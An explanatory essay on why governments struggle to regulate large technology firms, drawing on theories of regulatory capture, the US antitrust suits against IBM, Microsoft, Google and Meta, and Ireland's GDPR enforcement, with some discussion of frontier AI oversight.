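# Why governments struggle to restrain large technology firms: talent, lobbying money and legal resources

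## What regulators need and what large technology firms have

Governments use laws, agencies and court cases to regulate what technology firms build, how they treat customers and rivals, and what risks they place on other people. The newest regulation covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Governments have had mixed success with them, as they had earlier with software, search and social media companies. A common explanation is that the firms have more specialists who understand the technology, more money for lobbying and elections, and more lawyers. If so, governments could do better by hiring engineers, limiting political spending or paying for stronger legal teams, but these remedies will disappoint if the obstacle is something else.

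The state starts with one large advantage over firms, because it alone has the power to coerce. The economist Stigler made this point in *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article to which much of this debate goes back. The state can tax, and it can direct what firms do without their consent, which even the most powerful citizen cannot do. Explaining why governments struggle therefore requires showing where that power fails.

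### From a harm to an enforceable rule

A government that wants to restrain a firm has to notice a harm, write a rule, pass it, check compliance, punish breaches and survive an appeal. Failure at one step can undo success at all the others. A hypothetical law might require developers to test each new model's ability to help with cyberattacks before release.

Regulators must first know that a danger exists. Police crash records can reveal a dangerous car, but much of the evidence about an AI model is held by the company that trained it, including the training data, the results of internal tests and the logs of what users ask for. This is information asymmetry, which means that the firm knows far more about its product and its risks than the regulator does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safeguards for advanced models, including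 checking training data for security vulnerabilities, monitoring usage for illicit requests and giving the government models to test before release. Ball argues that only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility for any of them. Some governments have set up testing bodies to narrow the gap. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. The United States has CAISI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department that took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Ball points out that so few firms build frontier systems that legal oversight of their work does not require a massive increase in government capacity.

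Officials also need technical staff to write the rule, which must define which models it covers and what counts as an adequate test. Many proposals have set a threshold based on some characteristic of the model. Developers then began to build reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from large-scale training after the main training run. Ball notes that many of the older thresholds would have missed these models, even though the models were plainly at the frontier. Officials who want to avoid that kind of mistake will probably consult a developer.

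The rule needs votes to pass, and firms can spend money to influence those votes. They can pay lobbyists to argue against the cyberattack bill, contribute to campaigns, or fund a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. They can also offer a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law obliges them to keep, and argue that it makes the bill unnecessary. In the United States, a firm that loses in a state legislature can still press Congress to pass a federal law that overrides the state law, which is called preemption.

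Once the law is in force, a regulator has to check whether the developer ran the tests properly. In the European Union, this is the job of the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The Act uses that term for models that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. An office without enough engineers can confirm that a safety report exists but will have trouble judging whether it is true.

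Punishing a firm and defending the decision on appeal depend mainly on lawyers. The agency must prove a breach, and a rich defendant can dispute every document request, hire its own experts and make the case so expensive that the agency is tempted to accept a modest settlement. The firm can also challenge the law itself and ask for an injunction, a court order that stops a law or an action from taking effect, often while a case is being decided. Even a temporary injunction may be worth a great deal to a firm whose products change every few months.

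The threat of a lawsuit can also weaken a rule while it is still being drafted, before anyone files a suit. The legal scholar Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes American agency staff who seek an industry's help with a proposed rule largely because they want the rule to survive in court.

### Four theories of industry influence

Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, and that officials design and operate it mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry usually prefers rules that keep newcomers out to subsidies, which it would have to share with every newcomer. In return for such rules, it offers a political party the two things the party needs, votes and resources. His simple example was trucking. By the early 1930s railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks, and every American state limited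 the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds to a truck that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds to a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Limits were looser in states where farms had many trucks, so railroads got less of what they wanted where they faced farmers with a stake of their own. Limits were also looser where rail hauls were long, because trucks threatened those railroads less, and where roads were better.

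In Stigler's account, voters put up with such rules because learning about each policy takes more effort than it is worth to them. The political system responds mainly to strong preferences, so an industry can lose when a majority cares a great deal.

Later writers have narrowed Stigler's thesis. An essay in ProMarket counts overclaiming among the article's core weaknesses, citing mainly the "as a rule" sentence. According to the summary in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms, since they bear its costs more easily. Examples include drug approval and the US banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market. A large AI developer's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule serves the public, but it doesn't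 show that the rule fails to do so. Stigler mostly explained why industries seek regulation, so his theory fits a firm that fights a bill less well, although firms can use votes and resources to block laws as well as to obtain them.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is about why the public so rarely outspends an industry. Suppose a tariff brings five manufacturers $20 million a year each and costs 50 million households $4 each. Together the households lose twice what the manufacturers gain. But no household will spend a day fighting over $4, especially since it would benefit from repeal whether or not it helped, while each manufacturer can pay for a lobbyist and still come out far ahead. Small groups therefore organise, and large ones often don't. A single giant firm with an interest of its own is the extreme case, because it can act without waiting for anyone else.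 Olson thought particular industries have outsized power over questions that matter mainly to them, but run into other organised groups on issues that divide the whole country. American business as a whole, he noted, had failed to stop the growth of social welfare laws and progressive taxation. Oliver's *Paradox of Group Size* disputes even the advantage of particular industries, because larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute them. A campaign on behalf of millions needs only a small fraction of them to take part.

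Frequent litigants also have an advantage in court. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) divides litigants into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who go often and can therefore plan for favourable precedents as well as single wins. In disputes between American car makers and their dealers, a dealer who had lost a franchise wanted money. The manufacturer expected many similar suits and wanted a favourable reading of the law, so it might spend $40,000 on lawyers in a case it could have settled for $10,000. It settled the cases whose facts favoured the dealer and fought the others. Precedents would therefore come to favour the manufacturer even if the judges were perfectly fair.

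Galanter classed both regulatory agencies and the firms they regulate as repeat players, so his argument does not predict that rich firms beat governments. The US government at that time was very selective about its appeals, taking about a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. Governments have generally won more often in litigation than businesses have, according to the research that *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (2024) reviews. In *A Classic at 25*, Lempert doubted that anyone had yet shown that repeat playing matters or that the "haves" come out ahead in litigation at all. A narrower worry about new regulators remains. An agency bringing its first case under its first AI statute has little of the experience that makes a repeat player strong, while the firm it faces may have spent decades in court over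 other products.

Wagner's theory concerns how agencies write detailed rules. An American agency must consider every comment it receives on a proposed rule, and the law doesn't limit how long or technical the comments may be. Each unanswered point could become grounds for a lawsuit. As the file grows, groups with little money can't keep up and drop out, leaving the agency with one well-informed side. Wagner calls this information capture, meaning control over a regulatory decision through an excess of costly information. Her example is the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on toxic air pollutants. Before publishing a proposed rule, the agency recorded on average 153 meetings, letters and calls with industry, nine with state and local regulators, and 0.7 with public interest groups. These contacts don't prove influence, and Wagner treats the evidence on influence as preliminary. Her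 theory also depends on the duty to consider every comment, so it should apply best to agencies writing detailed AI rules and less well to legislatures, which have no such duty.

### Capture and honest dependence

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry. People use the term loosely. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article, now commonly associated with the idea, never uses the phrase. Engstrom (2013) distinguishes the classic version, in which organised interests win because others find it harder to organise, from "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which officials come to think like the industry.

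An official who has no other way to learn how a product works asks the people who make it. This dependence is honest, but from outside it looks much the same as selling out to the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites the view that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively "even if they wanted to", which is one reason they turn to industry experts. One environmental official whom Wagner quotes feared that without industry's help the agency would write ridiculous rules because it didn't understand what it was regulating.

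The distinction depends on what the regulator does with the firm's advice. Suppose a regulator asks a developer how to test for help with cyberattacks, and the developer supplies its own test. If government engineers can run a second test, find what the developer's version misses and insist on changes, the regulator has depended on the firm but kept its own judgement. If they cannot, the rule may come to favour the firm even when both sides act in good faith, which is why Wagner argues that information capture can happen even to officials who are determined to resist it. If the engineers could do these things but choose not to, because they hope for a job at the firm or no longer consider that it might be wrong, the regulator is captured in the older senses.

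A count of meetings is therefore weak evidence of undue influence, and so is the revolving door, the movement of staff between government bodies and the firms they oversee. A researcher who leaves a frontier developer for a government institute brings knowledge that the institute badly needs, along with old friendships and perhaps a plan to return. Better evidence would be a decision that went against the agency's own technical findings, or a firm's proposal that officials adopted without checking it when they had the means to do so. More engineers and compulsory disclosure reduce dependence on firms, while limits on later employment address personal incentives but would make a real staff shortage worse.

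### Explanations that do not depend on the firms' resources

A government may choose not to restrain the firms because it expects economic growth from them, wants their models for its armed forces, or fears that a slower domestic industry would give China an advantage. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes governments that compete through their AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote national interests, while companies behave strategically in that competition and sometimes try to capture the rules.

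An agency may also lack the legal authority to act, which hiring more staff would not fix. A competition regulator cannot impose safety tests merely because it employs people who could design them, and an American state cannot enforce a law that conflicts with the federal constitution.

Some people oppose new rules because they think the rules would do harm. Dickinson argues that societies have repeatedly greeted inventions, from the printing press to the elevator, with wonder, then fear, then bad legislation. In Dickinson's view, early rules lock in early designs and entrench large firms, while the general law of fraud, contract and injury already covers most of the damage a new technology can do. Ball takes the dangers of frontier AI more seriously but still rejects a central government regulator. Ball proposes that the government authorise private oversight bodies. Developers who chose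 to join one would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Such arguments are convenient for firms, but that is no reason to think them insincere or wrong. Dickinson's case rests partly on the danger that large technology firms would capture the new rules.

Government may also be slow regardless of what firms do. American rulemaking has accumulated so many procedural and analytical requirements that agencies avoid it, a process that Dickinson and other legal scholars call ossification. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argues that procedures meant to protect legitimacy and discourage capture can do the opposite. This explanation overlaps with Wagner's, since firms can only exploit procedures that exist. The two explanations should differ in cases where no powerful firm objects. If those cases take just as long, the procedures are enough to explain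 the delay.

Each explanation leaves different traces.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few technical staff | Officials miss a harm that insiders knew about, adopt a firm's definitions unchecked, or cannot verify its reports | The agency understood the problem well and still failed |
| Political money | A popular bill stalls or shrinks after firms spend against it, and legislators who depend on the money change sides | The bill passes despite heavy spending, or was failing before the spending began |
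| Legal resources | The firm's litigation produces long delays or cheap settlements, and the agency drops sound cases because of cost | The ruling rests on a point of law that a poor litigant would also have won |
| Government unwilling | Officials leave existing powers unused, yet act fast when a firm obstructs one of the state's own aims | Officials push hard for a rule and lose |
| No legal authority | The attempt fails on jurisdiction or constitutional limits, and a new statute cures the problem | The agency had clear powers and did not use them |
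| Belief that rules would do harm | People with no stake in the firms raise the same objections, and a narrower rule wins their support | Opposition continues unchanged after amendments have met the objections |
| Slow government | Delays are just as long where firms are weak or agree to the rule | Government moves quickly in comparable matters, or the delay starts with the firm's filings |

Several rows can fit a single case. An agency may lack authority today because lobbyists kept a clause out of a statute years ago, and a minister's belief that strict rules would hurt growth may come from a firm's briefing. The order of events helps distinguish the explanations, since lobbying is unlikely to explain a position an official held before it began. Spending figures are particularly hard to interpret because firms have most reason to spend against bills that look likely to pass. If a law passes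 after heavy spending, the money may have been useless, or the law might otherwise have been much stricter.

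## Antitrust suits against IBM, Microsoft, Google and Meta

Antitrust law lets the US government restrain a dominant firm without first passing a new statute. Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolise a market, and both the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take firms to court for it. The government must prove that the firm has monopoly power and that it gained or kept this power by improper means rather than through a better product, good management or luck, so a large market share alone is not enough. If the government proves both, the firm is liable, and the judge then decides on a remedy, which may be rules for the firm's conduct or a break-up.

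The antitrust suits against IBM, Microsoft, Google and Meta are a useful test of the legal-resources explanation because the government can sue without a vote in Congress, so lobbying should matter less and strength in court should matter more. Both sides are also repeat players in Galanter's sense. The government sought to break up all four companies. It won on liability against Microsoft and Google, lost to Meta and abandoned its case against IBM, and it has not broken up any of them.

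| | IBM | Microsoft | Google (search) | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | January 1969 | May 1998 | October 2020 | December 2020 |
| Trial | May 1975 to June 1981 | 76 days from October 1998 | September to November 2023 | April to May 2025 |
| Trial judge's ruling on liability | None: government dropped the case in January 1982 | For the government, April 2000 | For the government, August 2024 | For Meta, November 2025 |
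| Break-up sought | Several smaller computer companies | Separate companies for Windows and for applications | Sale of the Chrome browser | Sale of Instagram and WhatsApp |
| Position in late 2026 | Closed | Closed: conduct rules, upheld in 2004 | Conduct rules, with both sides appealing | FTC appealing |

### Thirteen years against IBM

The Justice Department sued IBM on the last working day of Lyndon Johnson's presidency. By the government's estimate, IBM took about 70% of the revenue from general-purpose computers. The government accused IBM of protecting this position by selling hardware and software together at a single price, building "fighting machines" meant to scare off rivals rather than make a profit, and announcing products it had reason to think it could not deliver on time.

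More than six years passed before the trial began, and the trial lasted another six. Discovery, the stage in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses, did not start until 1972. The two sides exchanged 30 million pages in two years, according to Time's *The Case of the Century*. More than 950 witnesses gave evidence, although History of Information's *The Antitrust Case, U.S. v. IBM, is Tried and Eventually Withdrawn* notes that only 87 appeared in court. The rest gave sworn answers beforehand, and on some trial days the lawyers read their answers aloud.

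Figures for the size of the legal teams are poor. A joke in Time about the opening of the trial implies that the two sides had 19 lawyers in the courtroom between them, but this leaves out everyone who worked behind them. IBM's law firm, Cravath, Swaine & Moore, had about 100 lawyers in the late 1960s. A former Cravath lawyer recalls in dwkcommentaries' *The IBM Antitrust Litigation* that the firm opened a special office for the private suits competitors had filed against IBM, and that IBM ran a school to teach its lawyers about computers. IBM's general counsel, Nicholas Katzenbach, had been US Attorney General.

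The Reagan administration reportedly put the government's costs for the whole case at up to $13.4 million. Estimates of IBM's costs differ widely. Feder (1982), in *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position*, reported a belief that the company had spent several million dollars in all, while Anderson (2000), in *The toll of legal attacks*, gave a figure of tens of millions each year. The second estimate seems more plausible for a defence on this scale, but neither is reliable enough to calculate a ratio of IBM's spending to the government's.

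IBM's money did buy one clear advantage. Control Data, a rival that had sued IBM in 1968, had built a large database of IBM's alleged misconduct and was helping the Justice Department. In 1973 IBM settled with Control Data for about $80 million in cash and assets, and Control Data agreed to hand over the database. IBM destroyed it at once, which set back the government's preparation, according to the legal scholar Tim Wu in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2023).

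But much of the delay came from the government. Feder agrees with IBM's lead lawyer, Thomas Barr, that little happened in the first three years. The government then took almost three years to present its evidence, and during the trial it began a new round of discovery to find out what IBM had been doing since 1974. Barr complained that a whole new team of government lawyers had to learn the case from the beginning. The government's chief lawyer, Robert Staal, blamed IBM for refusing to negotiate over documents. Judge David Edelstein let the lawyers call witnesses almost without limit.

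By the start of the IBM trial, more than half of the practices the government challenged involved products that had not existed in 1969, according to Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020). The computer consultant John Diebold said that the government's lawyers did not understand what they were doing. Time quoted his complaint that the lawyers had cut their count of IBM's competitors from eight to four while some 300 new firms entered the industry. Staal replied that Diebold had dropped out of the case to avoid producing evidence that would hurt IBM.

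William Baxter, the antitrust chief under President Reagan, ended the case in January 1982 after a six-month review, calling it "without merit". According to the Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995), Baxter thought that IBM might well have a monopoly, but that it had won its market share legally and that the evidence of unlawful acts was "very, very weak". By Barr's count, 16 federal judges had ruled for IBM in antitrust actions, and appeal rulings in favour of Kodak and AT&T had also weakened the government's legal position.

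The change of president also mattered. Baxter's predecessor had been open to a settlement without a break-up, but Jimmy Carter's election defeat cut that review short. A junior government lawyer told Feder that a case that passes through so many antitrust chiefs is bound to reach one who disagrees with it. Baxter did not oppose break-ups in general, however. On the day he dropped the IBM case, he also announced a settlement in which AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. The Register's *DoJ's MS-busting budget a bargain* (1999) puts the government's costs, in 1999 dollars, at more than $29 million for IBM and $34 million for AT&T. AT&T could afford excellent lawyers too. The government spent similar amounts against similarly rich opponents, but it broke up AT&T and won nothing from IBM, which suggests that the evidence mattered more than the money.

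### What the IBM suit changed without a verdict

Wu argues that the case restrained IBM anyway. In late 1968, as the lawsuit approached, IBM's general counsel warned that the company would lose if it had to defend selling software and hardware as a package. IBM's chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., decided to separate them, hoping for a quick settlement. In June 1969 IBM began to lease 17 programs separately, and an independent software industry developed over the following years. Wu also suspects that fear of antitrust trouble helps explain why IBM later let Microsoft sell its operating system to other PC makers, although he admits that this link is weaker.

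IBM made its decision on software before the government filed the suit, so it was the threat of a case that prompted the decision. At most, the thirteen years of litigation that followed discouraged IBM from reversing it.

Levy and Welzer (1985), in *System Error*, agree that the suit may have discouraged bundling but think it hurt customers because a firm that expects a court to cut its market share has less reason to defend that share with low prices. Studies of mainframe computers, the large machines that businesses used, put IBM's prices 30% to 40% above those of comparable rivals in 1967. By 1981–83, when the suit was collapsing, IBM was charging 20% less than its rivals. Its share of the revenue of the 100 largest data-processing firms fell from 50% in 1968 to 31% in 1979, then recovered to about 36%. The timing fits their theory, but new competitors and new kinds of computer were arriving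 in the same years, and the three studies behind the price figures used somewhat different methods.

### Microsoft: a fast win and a lost break-up

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998, alleging that it had used illegal tactics to defeat Netscape Navigator, a web browser that threatened the Windows operating system's monopoly. The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, was determined to keep the case short, so he allowed each side twelve witnesses, plus two in rebuttal, and required witnesses to submit their main testimony in writing. The trial began five months after the complaint.

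The government also hired David Boies, who had worked on IBM's defence as a young lawyer at Cravath and was by then one of the best-known trial lawyers in the country. Vanity Fair's *The Man Who Ate Microsoft* put his fee at about $114,000 up to November 1999, or some $40 an hour, a fifteenth of his usual rate. Although the government could not match a private client's fees, it could offer a famous case. Boies's questioning of Bill Gates, Microsoft's founder, badly damaged Gates's credibility.

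By April 2000 the Justice Department had spent $9.4 million on its suit against Microsoft, including $3.7 million on outside experts and consultants, according to CBS News' *How Much Did Suing Microsoft Cost?*. This was 1.9% of the Antitrust Division's funding over five years, which implies a budget of about $100 million a year. In October 1999, when the department had spent about $7 million, The Register guessed from Microsoft's accounts that the company had spent at least $150 million. These figures exclude the states' costs, and the estimate for Microsoft is rough, but Microsoft probably outspent the department by about twenty to one.

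Microsoft lost anyway. In November 1999 Jackson issued findings of fact that the company had monopoly power over operating systems for ordinary personal computers and had waged a long campaign to keep Navigator from weakening it. Such findings help the winning side on appeal, because an appeals court decides questions of law afresh but sets aside a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong. Settlement talks failed, and in April 2000 Jackson ruled that Microsoft had broken the law. Two months later he ordered it to split into two companies.

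In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the central charge, that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly. The judges rejected the claim that it had tried to monopolise browsers and sent the claim about tying its browser to Windows back to be reconsidered under a stricter test. They also overturned the break-up, because part of its legal basis had gone and because Jackson had adopted the government's plan almost unchanged after a single hearing, without taking evidence on facts that Microsoft disputed. Jackson had also given secret interviews to journalists during the case and made insulting remarks about Microsoft's executives. The appeals judges found no actual bias but assigned the case to another judge.

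Expensive lawyers had little to do with this part of the result. Microsoft's team had to raise the errors, but any competent lawyer would have done so. The government lost the remedy because of the same haste that had helped it at trial.

The appeals judges also worried that just over six years had passed since the first conduct at issue, a period they said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". After so long, a ban may apply to tactics the firm no longer needs, and a judge who orders a break-up has to guess how it will affect a market quite different from the one in the complaint. By 2001 Microsoft's Internet Explorer had overtaken Navigator, and the internet company AOL had bought Netscape.

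George W. Bush had become president by then. In July 2001, his Justice Department hired a well-regarded trial lawyer, Philip Beck, as lead counsel (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Announces Appointment of Lead Counsel for Microsoft Case*, 2001). In September it gave up both the break-up and the tying claim. PBS NewsHour's *Justice Dept. Will Not Seek Microsoft Breakup* (2001) described this as a reversal of the Clinton administration's strategy. The department's own *Justice Department Informs Microsoft of Plans for Further Proceedings* (2001) cited the appeal ruling and the need for prompt and certain relief. Both accounts are probably right, because the ruling had made a break-up much harder to get but had not forbidden it, and a Democratic administration might have tried again.

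The two sides settled in November 2001. Microsoft agreed to disclose technical information that rival software needed to work with Windows, and not to punish computer makers for promoting competing products. Massachusetts sought tougher terms, but the appeals court upheld the settlement in June 2004, six years after the complaint and four years after the break-up order.

### What a year of delay is worth

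A firm can profit from a lawsuit that it expects to lose, provided it can carry on with the disputed practice in the meantime. Microsoft's size in the late 1990s gives a sense of the sums. It made over $19 billion in fiscal 1999, according to Thurrott (1999), in *U.S. government spent only $13 million on MS antitrust case*, a figure that refers to revenue. Suppose that 5% of this revenue depended on the disputed practices and that Microsoft kept 40 cents of each dollar as profit. One more year of those practices would then be worth

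$19 billion × 0.05 × 0.40 = $380 million.

Even if The Register's whole estimate of $150 million were the legal bill for that one year, Microsoft would still come out $230 million ahead. The delay would pay for itself as long as the practices accounted for at least 2% of revenue. For IBM, even $50 million a year for lawyers would have been only 0.7% of its 1971 revenue of $7.2 billion.

The 5% and the 40 cents are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out some of the ways a lawsuit can hurt a firm. IBM's lawyers gained so much influence over its business that executives could not talk openly about market share. Private plaintiffs can also sue for damages after the government sues. A judge can remove much of the incentive by ordering the firm to stop the practice while the case continues, or by limiting witnesses, as Jackson did.

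Website publishers suing Google over its advertising technology accuse it of seeking a "multi-year delay", according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. Google wants to pause their trial while it appeals against a related government victory. A pause would postpone any damages, but that incentive doesn't prove that Google is delaying on purpose, since any defendant with a serious appeal has an ordinary reason to ask for a pause.

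### Google: liability without a break-up

Google paid Apple, other phone makers, mobile carriers and browser companies to make its search engine the default on their products. The Justice Department and eleven states sued in October 2020, arguing that these deals kept rivals from getting the users and data they needed to improve. Judge Amit Mehta agreed in August 2024. According to his ruling, Google paid $26.3 billion under such contracts in 2021. Google's accounts don't show what it paid lawyers for the case, but the amount must be tiny by comparison.

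The government asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, stop paying for default placement and share data with competitors. In September 2025 he refused the first two requests. Google can still pay to be the default, but it may no longer sign exclusive deals and must give qualified competitors some of its search data. Mehta thought the government had overreached on Chrome because it had not tied Google's dominance closely enough to owning the browser. He also thought a ban on payments could badly hurt the phone and browser companies that rely on the money. The market had changed since 2020 as AI chatbots began to answer the kinds of questions people used to type into a search engine, and Mehta was wary of predicting where that would lead.

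His reasoning on Chrome drew on the 2001 Microsoft appeal ruling, which called for a clear causal link between a firm's illegal acts and its monopoly before a court breaks the firm up. A precedent that Microsoft's lawyers helped to win therefore protected Google in 2025.

Both sides have appealed. Federal enforcers want the appeals court to uphold liability and stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' argument that, without such a ban, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google argues that it competed on the merits and so broke no law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*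 (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, which suggests that Google was not simply trying to delay the case.

The government and Google are also still arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the 2025 order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google accuses enforcers of demanding more than the order requires. Every rule about conduct can lead to this kind of dispute, and the firm knows its own systems far better than the government does. A break-up would be harder to obtain but might need less supervision afterwards.

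In a separate case about advertising technology, a federal judge in Virginia ordered Google to open its business to rivals but again refused to break up the company. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counted this as the third failure in three recent attempts to break up a major technology company.

### Meta: a market that had moved

The second of those failures was the FTC's suit against Meta. The company, then called Facebook, bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC reviewed both purchases at the time and allowed them. In December 2020 it sued to undo them, arguing that Facebook had bought its rivals instead of competing with them.

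The judge, James Boasberg, dismissed the first complaint in June 2021 because the FTC had not adequately supported its claim about Facebook's market share. The agency filed a stronger version that August, and the case reached trial in April 2025. By then it depended on how to define the market. The FTC said that Meta had a monopoly over "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and excluded the video services TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that both belonged in the market. He also ruled that the FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the ruling, not just years earlier, and that the agency had failed to do so.

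Users' habits had changed a great deal by then. Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Meta has an interest in presenting the figures this way, and the figures partly reflect its own choices because it designs the feeds. In October 2026, the FTC was still asking the appeals court to reinstate its suit, MediaPost reported in *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

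Money may have helped Meta at this trial. Boasberg relied partly on evidence about where people go when they can't or don't use Meta's apps, and some of it came from an experiment in which Meta's expert witness paid people to cut their use. A poorer defendant could not easily have produced that evidence. But nearly nine years passed between the Instagram purchase and the lawsuit's first ruling, and the FTC itself was responsible for most of that delay. It could have tried to block the deal in 2012, when Instagram was still a separate company with about a dozen employees.

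### Lawyers, judges and presidents

Changes of administration explain the outcomes of the IBM and Microsoft cases better than those of the Google and Meta cases. Donald Trump's first administration sued Google, Joe Biden's took the case to trial, and Trump's second continued to demand that Google sell Chrome. The FTC's suit against Meta also survived two changes of president. These governments wanted to restrain the firms and pursued them for years, but neither case led to a break-up.

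The difficulty of the law explains more than the companies' legal resources do. Baxter doubted that IBM had done anything illegal, and the FTC could not prove that Meta had a current monopoly. Both weaknesses would have helped even a defendant with modest lawyers, although good lawyers and economists make such weaknesses easier to expose.

When the government proved its case, judges were cautious about the remedy. They wanted firm evidence that a break-up would restore competition, and they worried about damaging products that millions of people used. Long litigation adds to these worries because it gives the market more time to change. Legal spending may therefore affect the remedy indirectly, by paying for every motion and appeal available to a firm. This explanation only partly fits the Microsoft case, in which Judge Jackson ordered a break-up after about two years and the order failed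 partly because of his haste.

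## Ireland's enforcement of European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as the user's consent, and to tell people what they do with it. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. European privacy regulators should be in a much stronger position than American antitrust enforcers, who have to persuade a judge before they can change a firm's conduct, because the European regulators make the decision themselves and leave the firm to appeal. But Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises most of the large US platforms, had received barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion in fines it had imposed by September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

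### How one country came to supervise the platforms

Under the GDPR, a company that operates across Europe deals mainly with its lead authority, the regulator of the country where it has its main European base. Ireland's regulator is the lead authority for most large technology firms because they are established there (Meyer, 2024, *Yet another Big Tech company faces a regulatory crackdown over AI privacy*). The rule spares a firm from answering to some thirty regulators at once. It also means a firm chooses its regulator when it chooses where to put its European headquarters.

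The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the regulators of the other countries concerned. They can object to its findings, its proposed penalty or the scope of the investigation. The lead authority must then either amend the draft or refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit. The board's ruling is binding, and the lead authority must follow it in its final decision.

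The company can appeal against the final decision in the Irish courts. Since February 2026 it can also challenge the board's ruling directly in the EU courts. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, won that right in a case summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR* (2026). One fine can therefore lead to lawsuits in both court systems.

### The advertising complaints of May 2018

On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints on behalf of an Austrian Facebook user and a Belgian Instagram user. Meta, then called Facebook, had rewritten its terms of service to make personalised advertising part of its contract with users, and argued that it therefore didn't need their consent.

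Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took more than three years to produce a draft decision. In the version that noyb published in October 2021, the DPC criticised Facebook for explaining itself badly but accepted that a contract could justify its personalised advertising. It proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million. Other regulators objected and asked for higher fines, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta fined €390 million over GDPR breaches*. In December 2022 the European Data Protection Board rejected the contract argument. The DPC then fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram and gave it three months to comply, according to SCL's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta Ireland nearly €400 million* (2023).

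In April 2023 Meta switched to a different justification, its "legitimate interests", which also doesn't require consent. Norway's regulator thought Meta was still breaking the law, so it imposed a temporary measure in Norway and asked the board to step in under an emergency procedure. On 27 October 2023 the board ordered Ireland to ban Meta from using either justification for this advertising anywhere in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

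Meta sued the board in the EU's General Court and lost on 9 December 2026. The court held that Facebook and Instagram could operate without personalised advertising, and that Meta's violations had continued for months after the Irish deadline (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026). Meta can still appeal on points of law. Its separate appeal in Ireland against the €390 million fine was still pending in April 2026, nearly eight years after the complaints.

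### Fines imposed and fines collected

The seven largest Irish fines all went to technology companies.

| Fine | Company | Decision | Subject | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1.2 billion | Meta (Facebook) | May 2023 | Sending European users' data to the US | Under appeal |
| €530 million | TikTok | April 2025 | Giving staff in China access to European users' data | Violations upheld, amount undecided |
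| €405 million | Meta (Instagram) | September 2022 | Children's data | Under appeal |
| €403 million | Google | September 2026 | Location data | Under challenge |
| €390 million | Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | December 2022 | Legal basis for personalised advertising | Under appeal |
| €345 million | TikTok | September 2023 | Children's data | Under appeal |
| €310 million | LinkedIn | October 2024 | Behavioural analysis and targeted advertising | Supreme Court to hear preliminary issues |

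In November 2026 the DPC fined the operator of the dating app Tinder €11 million. The operator is also contesting its fine in the High Court.

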